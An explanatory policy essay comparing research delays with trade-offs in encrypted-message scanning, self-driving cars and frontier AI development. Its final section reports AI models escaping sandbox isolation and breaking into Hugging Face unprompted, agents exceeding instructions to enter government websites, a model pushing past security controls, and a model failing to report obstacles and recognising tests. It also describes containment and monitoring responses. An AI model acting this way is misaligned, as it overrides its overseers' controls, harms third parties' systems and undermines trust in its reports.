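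Levy and Robinson can't say how many of those cases depended on a company's report, because nobody had collected the data. As companies encrypt their services, they lose most of the checks that produce these reports. Without that data, the number of children this puts at risk is unknown, though it is unlikely to be small.

The competing value is the privacy of everyone who sends a message, including journalists and political dissidents. Children need privacy too. Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, and that a scanner that alerts parents could expose a gay teenager who has not come out to them. They also consider someone planning to leave a violent partner. The partner may already have put spying software on the family's phones, and a scanner gives that partner another tool to abuse.

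### Britain: a power in reserve

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to order a company to deal with child sexual abuse content by using technology that Ofcom has accredited as accurate enough. Ofcom can instead order the company to do the research itself, using its "best endeavours" to develop or find such technology.

In September 2023, as Parliament was finishing the law, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was technically feasible. Both sides could accept this assurance because they could interpret it differently. Supporters of scanning could take it to mean that orders would follow once classifiers improved, while opponents who thought that safe scanning of encrypted messages was impossible could conclude that Ofcom would never issue one. Parliament was therefore able to pass the law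 without saying which interpretation was right.

Ofcom cannot require accredited technology until the government has set minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom consulted on them until March 2025 and gave its advice in May 2026. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) that September, nearly three years after the Act became law. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom chose to accredit products through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. This choice is questionable because the system depends heavily on accuracy and developers have an interest in the result.

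Even an accurate scanner could be used for other kinds of surveillance. Ofcom must also decide whether an order is "necessary and proportionate", so the regulator may have to resolve the conflict that Parliament avoided.

### Europe: from compulsory scanning to an exemption

The European Commission began with a trade-off in favour of child protection. In May 2022 it proposed a regulation, which critics call Chat Control, that would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. In November 2023 the European Parliament instead supported protecting encryption and allowing scanning orders only as a last resort, with a judge's approval and a time limit.

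The member states could not agree among themselves for another two years. A July 2025 draft limited scanning to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. That November the states dropped compulsory scanning and proposed letting companies scan voluntarily. Critics quoted by Tsai said this proposal would still pressure companies to "volunteer".

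*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that, a year later, negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the member states had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law but still disagreed about the rest. At least nine countries wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval.

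The seventh round of talks ended without agreement in December 2026, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reports in *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*. A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. Encrypted messages may not remain exempt. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter from 594 researchers in 34 countries, warns that the latest proposal is ambiguous about whether scanning could extend to encrypted services.

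### A million false alarms a day

Suppose people send a billion innocent messages a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That is

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 false alarms a day.

If they also send 10,000 messages that contain abuse, and the classifier catches 90% of these, it flags 9,000 messages correctly and a million wrongly. Amsterdam's welfare model had the same problem when it screened ordinary applications, few of which needed investigating.

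| Innocent messages wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 47% |

A large company could afford to check a million flags a day. At 30 seconds each, it would need about 1,050 people working eight hours a day, and Facebook had 15,000 moderators when Abelson and colleagues wrote. But those employees would look at a million innocent private messages every day, including intimate pictures that teenagers had sent each other.

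The 0.1% rate is also optimistic. The researchers who signed the 2026 letter know of no evidence that anyone can reliably detect new images or grooming with error rates below a few percent. A rate of a few percent would be worse than the first row of the table. They are also more pessimistic than before about detecting known images. Levy and Robinson wrote in 2022 that established hash functions had excellent false positive rates. According to the letter, recent research shows that all the widely used ones are much less precise and secure than their makers claimed, and that attackers could use them to generate false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people.

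### What research can improve

Good design can make up for some errors. Suppose Apple's system had wrongly matched 0.1% of innocent photos. Someone with 10,000 photos would have had about ten false matches, but if the errors were independent, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 matches would have been about one in four million. But the errors might not be independent, because people take many similar photos, and an enemy could send someone 30 doctored pictures. The threshold would also miss a person with 29 abuse images, and it would be of little use against grooming, where a single conversation may be the only evidence.

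Companies can also look for abuse without reading messages. A new account that contacts many children, most of whom reject it, may belong to someone trying to groom them. Metadata, such as who contacted whom, is often available even when the messages are encrypted. Better analysis of it could help companies close suspicious accounts sooner. They can also make it easier for children to report abuse.

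Levy and Robinson doubt that metadata can replace scanning. A pattern that suggests abuse might come from a spammer, and most kinds of abuse produce less distinctive patterns. Police also need evidence before they search a home or arrest someone, and a program's estimate that someone is likely to be an offender would rarely be enough. A report from a child who has kept the messages is much stronger evidence, but many children never report the abuse.

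### A scanner built for one purpose

The critics' most important objection is that anyone who controls a scanner's list of targets can make it search for something else, no matter how accurate the scanner is. Abelson and colleagues write that "only policy decisions" would stop governments from extending the scanning to other material. Users can't check the list because the images on it are illegal to possess.

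China set a precedent in 2009 when it required every new computer sold there to include a program called Green Dam. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. The program was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

Apple's rule that two jurisdictions must supply each image was meant to prevent this kind of misuse. Abelson and colleagues ask what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. They also doubt that Apple could resist a determined government, because Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

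Levy and Robinson think the problem is "relatively simple to fix". Child-protection organisations around the world would agree on a single list, independent auditors would inspect it in private, and cryptography would let anyone confirm that their phone used only that list. They expect the legal and political obstacles to be harder than the technical ones, but think people can overcome both.

This would make it much harder to add to the list in secret, but it has two weaknesses. First, an attacker could alter a real abuse image so that its hash also matched, say, a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. Auditors would see only the abuse image and approve it. Second, a government could expand the list openly by passing a law. Cryptography could then show people that their phones search for political material, but it couldn't stop the search.

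Whether research can resolve the conflict therefore depends partly on what people mean by privacy. If they mean that no innocent message reaches a stranger, a nearly perfect scanner with a trustworthy list would come close to protecting it, and the conflict is a dilemma in practice. If they mean that only the sender and recipient control who learns what a message contains, any scanner that reports its findings violates it, and the conflict is a true dilemma. Many of the scientists hold the second view. The open letter of September 2025, quoted in Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, states that scanning on the device undermines encryption "regardless of its technical implementation".

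Critics have not always separated the technical objection to scanning from the objection in principle. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), who helped organise an earlier letter, wrote that the technology is "simply not there yet". That invites lawmakers to wait for better technology, which someone who rejects scanning in principle should not want.

### The case for going ahead

Child-protection groups reply that every year of delay leaves children in danger. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) urged the Irish government, which was chairing the talks, to reach agreement "without delay". The IWF also believes that matching known images is effective and compatible with privacy, and companies already do this on unencrypted services. A coalition of children's rights groups wants permanent rules that also cover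 grooming, because matching known images can't protect a child whose abuse is just beginning.

This is a strong argument for settling the rules on unencrypted services, where the Commission says legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching. It is weaker for encrypted services, because a company's record of finding images on its own servers doesn't show that it can safely put a scanner on a billion phones. Attackers can study a scanner on a phone, and offenders can disable it or switch to another app.

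Levy and Robinson make the best case for scanning on phones, because they ask what each kind of abuse requires. They accept that offenders who share images with each other would try to disable a scanner, but a child who is being groomed has no reason to. They suggest that a language model on the child's phone could look for signs of grooming and warn the child. It could also offer to send the conversation to a moderator, but nothing would leave the phone unless the child agreed.

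This largely avoids the conflict, even on the stricter view of privacy, because people have always been free to show others the messages they receive. A warning won't help a child who trusts the abuser and ignores it, and a mistaken warning could damage an innocent relationship. Levy and Robinson say researchers need to study these effects. Abelson and colleagues would object that a later update could make the software report conversations without asking. But the proposal is much less intrusive than reporting people automatically, and researchers could test whether it works.

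The scientists who signed the 2026 letter also support the Parliament's alternative proposal to scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. This is a compromise, since police would miss offenders nobody suspects. Encrypted services also pose a technical problem. Police would need a way to install the scanner only on the suspect's phone, because putting one on every phone would expose everyone to its misuse, even if it stayed off until a court ordered otherwise.

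### When more research prolongs a dispute

Both sides have spent years presenting evidence, but they have moved closer mainly through political bargaining. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz offers an explanation. He starts with the 2000 US presidential election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida, where machines had failed to record a valid choice on more than 175,000 ballots.

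Sarewitz imagines handing the count to a team of neutral experts. Statisticians would estimate how often the machines failed, engineers would study how they punched holes, and psychologists would examine whether the ballot's layout had confused people. The experts would still have to decide whether to count what voters meant or only what they had marked, which is not a scientific question. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule used. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the process.

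Sarewitz argues that research on a complicated problem often gives each side more facts to support its existing position. Different disciplines study different parts of the problem, and each discipline tends to suit certain values. Apparent scientific uncertainty may therefore be a set of sound findings that don't fit together. Sarewitz concludes that people must settle the conflict of values through politics before science can help them much.

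The scanning debate fits this description well. Child-protection organisations count images, reports and victims, while security researchers count errors and ways to attack a system, and both sets of findings can be correct. A cryptographer could not decide how much surveillance to accept just from a better estimate of the number of children at risk. People who think a phone should never report its owner would still object to scanning if it made fewer errors.

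But Sarewitz's argument does not apply to every conflict. Better data improved both accuracy and fairness in property tax valuation, where assessors already agreed that the tax should be proportional to value. Quick acceptance is also a limited test of a decision, since people can accept a wrong one. If a parliament had settled the scanning question in 2021, it might have approved Apple's design before researchers found its weaknesses.

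### Signs that a promised solution is an excuse

Asking each side what it would do if the research succeeded is one way to find out whether research could settle a dispute. If engineers built a scanner that never made a mistake, many supporters would want it on every phone, and many of the scientists would still oppose it. Research on accuracy can't settle their dispute, although it might persuade undecided people.

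Another warning sign is research that measures only part of what people disagree about. Britain's standards cover how accurately a product detects abuse. A company could meet them without showing that its scanner can't be used for other purposes, and a government could then describe the technology as ready.

Waiting is also suspicious if nobody has said when it will end. Britain has defined success, at least for accuracy, but ministers have set no date by which they will either find a suitable technology or admit that there isn't one. The EU's temporary rules have an end date, but Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) described them as the revival of an earlier temporary regime, and lawmakers could renew them again in 2028.

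Who does the research also matters. An order to use "best endeavours" would assign it to a company that may have promised its customers never to read their messages. Such a company has a strong incentive to report that it tried and failed. Funding an independent team with public money would be better evidence that a government wants an answer.

While Britain postpones the decision, encrypted services go unscanned, which protects their users' privacy but leaves some abuse undiscovered. A government that prefers this outcome could say so and defend it. EU negotiators came closer to doing that when they provisionally exempted encrypted messages. They put privacy first on those services without promising that a better scanner would soon make the choice unnecessary.

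## Self-driving cars: the cost of waiting for safer technology

Researchers have tried to estimate the harm from waiting for safer self-driving cars, whereas nobody knows how many children are at risk while Britain waits for a safe way to scan encrypted messages. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and more than 90% of crashes involve human error, such as speeding or drunk driving. Computers don't drink or get tired, but they make other mistakes. A government can allow self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, or keep them off the roads until research has made them much safer.

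### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research organisation RAND modelled this choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compares letting people buy self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the number of deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies the assumptions. The main ones are how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how quickly self-driving cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold. The model doesn't predict which assumptions will come true, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations.

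RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070, early release saves 1.1 million lives and waiting saves 580,000.

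In the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the combinations, and at best it led to about the same number of deaths. Even that result required the cars to improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible because the software learns largely from situations it encounters on the road. Kalra compared the cars to new human drivers, who also have to drive to become good at it.

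Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the two researchers' view that a "middle ground" might save the most lives, because people may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from each other. They did not conclude that 10% was the right threshold. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time and said this had no influence on the work. The connection is less worrying because anyone can rerun the model with other assumptions.

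### When waiting wins

A smaller version of the calculation, with invented figures, shows what waiting would need in order to win. Suppose 400,000 people would die on a country's roads each decade if people did all the driving. Then

lives saved in a decade = 400,000 × share of miles the new cars drive × how much safer they are.

If the country releases the cars early, they drive 10%, 30%, 60% and 80% of all miles in the next four decades, and are 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% safer than people, respectively. In the second decade, for example, they save 400,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 60,000 lives. If the country waits, researchers need two decades to make the cars 90% safer than people. The cars then drive 20% of all miles in the third decade and 60% in the fourth.

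| Lives saved | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Decade 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 4,000 | 60,000 | 216,000 | 288,000 | 568,000 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 72,000 | 216,000 | 288,000 |
| Early release, fast research | 4,000 | 108,000 | 216,000 | 288,000 | 616,000 |
| Waiting, fast research | 0 | 72,000 | 216,000 | 288,000 | 576,000 |
| Early release, then a 20-year ban | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 72,000 | 76,000 |

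In the rows marked "fast research", researchers make the cars 90% safer in one decade without needing widespread use. This reduces the extra deaths from waiting from 280,000 to 40,000. Waiting is still worse, because a country that released the cars early gets the better software too. Waiting is better only if early release does lasting damage, for instance if companies can't upgrade the cars they have sold or early crashes turn the public against the technology.

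Groves took the second possibility seriously, warning that "the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years" if the public was not ready for deaths (quoted in Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*). In the last row of the table, such a ban lasts through the second and third decades, and early release saves far fewer lives than waiting.

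If early release has a probability p of leading to a ban, and waiting carries no such risk, early release saves an average of 568,000 − 492,000p lives. Waiting saves 288,000, which is more if p is above 57%. With fast research, waiting saves more lives if p is above about 7%. A government should therefore worry much more about a backlash if companies can improve their cars without selling them widely.

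### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service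 the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The backlash was severe but fell on one company. Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and kept driving in the same city. Kalra had feared that a crash involving even a relatively safe car could halt the whole industry. Cruise's experience suggests that regulators can punish one firm without stopping the others, at least when another firm has a better record. It also suggests that honesty after a crash matters a great deal, a factor the model doesn't include.

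*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2026) cites a survey which found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them and 61% would be afraid to ride in one. A worse crash could still lead to the wider ban that Groves described.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where it drives most.

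| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures count every crash that involved contact with a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked. The largest reduction came at intersections, where Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 for Waymo against 169 for human drivers).

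Other researchers can check the results, because Waymo publishes its data and has to report its crashes to the federal regulator. The figures for human drivers are less certain. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

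The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Insurance claims can partly check whether this explains Waymo's better record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Waymo had 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so old cars explain little of the difference.

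The results may not hold elsewhere, because they exclude freeways and none of the five areas gets much snow. They also don't measure how safe other companies' cars are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal regulator, but it does not use mileage, so it can show which types of crash make up a larger share of the total but not whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

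The evidence on deaths is much weaker. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had three or four over the distance Waymo has driven. If the expected number is three, cars no safer than human drivers would still have at most one fatal crash about a fifth of the time. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but nobody has yet measured one, and the RAND model is about deaths.

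Waymo's progress also casts doubt on the assumption in Kalra and Groves's model that self-driving cars could not plausibly improve fast without widespread use. Waymo's total mileage is less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, and a study cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* had already found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. A small fleet, together with simulations and test drives, was apparently enough for fast improvement. Deciding in 2017 to delay widespread sales may therefore have been less harmful than the model suggested.

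The case for waiting is weaker now, at least for Waymo in these cities. Its overall crash rate would satisfy even a rule requiring 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Each additional million miles that its cars drove in place of human drivers would prevent about three injury crashes.

### Using public roads for research

Putting self-driving cars on the road is a form of research. The cars meet situations that their designers did not think of, and the crash figures show whether earlier predictions of safety were right. Companies usually begin with an employee behind the wheel, then remove the employee in a small area, and expand if the results are good. Expanding in stages combines making a trade-off with doing more research first, since some people get the benefits early and a mistake affects fewer people than it would after a national launch.

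The stages work only if each one gives reliable evidence about the next. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a software update or a new city can make past results a poor guide.

A current investigation shows that companies can also fail to learn from their mistakes. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. In December 2025, the company issued a recall to fix this with new software. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every car. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, began reviewing whether the update had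 worked.

Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* discusses a comparison between self-driving cars and trials of a new cancer drug. People die of cancer while a trial is running, but that is not usually accepted as a reason to skip it. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling. However, research on people normally requires their consent, and patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part and can leave. Passengers in a driverless taxi have made a similar choice, but pedestrians crossing in front of it have not.

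Society lets 18-year-olds learn to drive without the consent of the pedestrians around them, who haven't agreed to share the road with self-driving cars either. The two cases differ because a fault in a company's software can affect thousands of cars, while a new driver's bad habits affect one, and because the company profits from what it learns. Since nobody can ask every pedestrian, the nearest substitute is permission from a government that answers to them, with conditions such as public crash data and agreed reasons for stopping the service. San Francisco had no power to grant or refuse that permission in 2023. A state commission let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services there around the clock, over the objections of city officials, less than two months before the Cruise crash.

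### Different victims

The RAND calculation has an advantage over California's estimate for its privacy rules, which had to compare money with control over personal data. RAND measures both the gain and the loss in road deaths, which nearly everyone wants to reduce, and counts a death caused by a computer the same as one caused by a drunk driver.

But the total doesn't show which people die. In the example above, the new cars kill 36,000 people in the first decade of early release, while human drivers would have killed 40,000 over the same miles. That saves 4,000 lives on net, but many of the 36,000 would otherwise have lived.

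This alone is not a strong objection. If the cars lower everybody's risk, each person has a reason to accept them beforehand, even though some will be unlucky. The objection becomes serious when some people's risk rises. Koopman imagines a country in which self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit by a speeding car at a school crossing. Few people would call that a success. In a less extreme example, robotaxi passengers face no risk, while pedestrian deaths triple. Total deaths would still fall, but the gains would go to people who could afford the ride.

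Waymo's figures show no such shift so far. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer with cyclists. The school bus violations are more worrying, because they endanger children in particular, and a low average injury rate can't show whether that risk has risen.

Koopman would replace the single total with a list of minimum standards. The cars would have to be at least as safe as human drivers overall, put no group at substantially greater risk, obey traffic laws and have no unresolved defect serious enough for a recall. A company could go ahead with imperfect cars, but not if they failed any of these standards, however many lives they saved.

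This protects people who are overlooked when only the total counts, but enforcing a standard can also cause deaths or injuries. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. If the regulator found that the school bus fault remained and took every Waymo car off the road, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week, based on the figures above. The regulator could probably avoid choosing between schoolchildren's safety and everyone else's by keeping the cars away from school bus routes when the buses run.

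Total deaths can also rise while deaths per mile fall, if cheap robotaxis lead people to travel more or to stop taking buses and trains, which are safer. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so its service reduces injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. That seems likely for a taxi service but is not certain.

A count of deaths also doesn't show who should be held responsible for them. A reckless driver can lose a licence or go to prison, but no individual was driving the Cruise taxi. Companies often blame the other driver, but Koopman thinks a better test is whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash. By that test, Cruise was responsible for the dragging but not for the first collision.

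### Jobs and the vote in Minneapolis

Driverless taxis benefit the companies that run them and their passengers, especially disabled people whom some human drivers refuse to carry. People who drive for a living may lose their jobs. The RAND model does not include these drivers, but a dispute in Minneapolis centred on them. Waymo has been testing its cars there with people behind the wheel and does not yet take customers.

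On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that the monitor would have needed a driving licence and earned at least the minimum wage. Supporters said thousands of drivers could otherwise lose their work. They also said the city would have time to study the cars, because the rule would not start until October 2027.

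Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the Minneapolis City Council's rules for autonomous rideshares, calling them "a back door ban". He wanted the state to regulate the cars instead, but the legislature had tried and failed to do so that spring because its members disagreed about safety and the local economy. On 15 October, seven council members voted to override the veto, two fewer than they needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

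Suppose a company wanted to replace 10 million miles of human driving a year in Minneapolis. At Waymo's average rates, this would prevent roughly 31 injury crashes a year, including two with a serious injury or a death, though Minneapolis winters could change that. It would also replace 250 full-time drivers, assuming each covers 40,000 miles a year. Calculating the number of deaths cannot settle how many jobs are worth losing to prevent one serious injury.

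However, the city might not have to choose. A driverless taxi with a monitor costs about as much to run as an ordinary taxi, so the rule would protect jobs mainly by keeping the service out. A charge of 50 cents a mile would let the service operate and raise $5 million a year, or $20,000 for each of the 250 drivers. The money would replace only part of their income, and some drivers would also miss the work itself. But the city could then decide who should pay for lost jobs separately from whether the cars are safe.

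Other cities want more say too. San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September, after driverless taxis had got in the way of emergency crews over several months (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In the week of the Minneapolis vote, neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study the cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. But it is unclear whether Minnesota cities have any legal authority to regulate driverless cars.

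## Frontier AI models: delaying training and release to do safety research

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them face a choice like the one over self-driving cars, where waiting for a safer product means more deaths on the road. But with frontier models the possible gains and losses are larger, and there are no crash statistics to inform the decision. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

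More capable models can also do more harm. People can misuse them to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and misaligned models can act against the instructions or intentions of the people running them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

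Misuse is close to a true dilemma, because a model that can find security flaws for a system's owner can also find them for a thief. Misalignment looks more like a dilemma in practice, since a model could in principle be both very capable and reliably obedient, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Research could therefore remove the conflict over misalignment, while for misuse it can mostly help companies control who uses a model and for what.

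### The delays of 2026

The main delays involved three stages of developing and releasing a model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. The company may then release it.

| Dates in 2026 | What the company delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its next model could be dangerously good at hacking |
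| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Announced 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| November to January, or longer | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment |

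OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the August slowdown was for securing the company's research environments, doing more alignment research and expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the next model, Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put in this category, and the company still released it, with stronger safeguards.

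The September pause followed disclosures that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by getting into government websites. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

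Those are real improvements, but they can't all be credited to the pause. The evaluation group METR had already been testing OpenAI's monitoring, and found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when its tests began. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its most capable models, and might have done so without pausing.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, which is useful when a software bug blocks it but dangerous when a security control does. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and did about as well on most other alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles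 that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain the model when it decided on the delay, though some news reports described the decision as holding back a finished model. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said no incident had prompted it. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

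Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. These moves may matter more than the six weeks, because the first group of staff has moved indefinitely. Engineers can fix many security weaknesses in six weeks, but that is little time to make progress on alignment.

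As of early December, there are no results to judge. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but it hasn't published a test for whether that progress is enough. The company also makes this decision itself, although it has let outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside it with access similar to an employee's (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

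The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This weakens the assumption that investors always punish caution, though it doesn't show that the delay was insincere.

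### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gives this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the next pretraining run can use whatever they find.

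A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the current one does, and the company gets it D days late. The company then loses

D × (1 − 1/s) days of progress.

If D is 42, the loss is about 2.4 days if the new model would speed up research by 6%, and 21 days if it would double the speed. The AI Futures Project's own model is much more detailed, and its results depend on uncertain estimates of how much AI already speeds up research.

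Amodei has acknowledged that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The two claims are compatible if he means the delay to the next model, which could arrive several weeks late while the more dangerous systems after it arrive only days late.

Anthropic is also trying out a second kind of delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Lifland's estimates are for two earlier milestones.

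| Wait after training each model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These waits achieve more than the six-week delay because they apply to every new model. Each wait postpones when researchers can use the new model to help build the next one, so the delays add up. The total is small, though, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and neither version of the wait adds nearly that much time.

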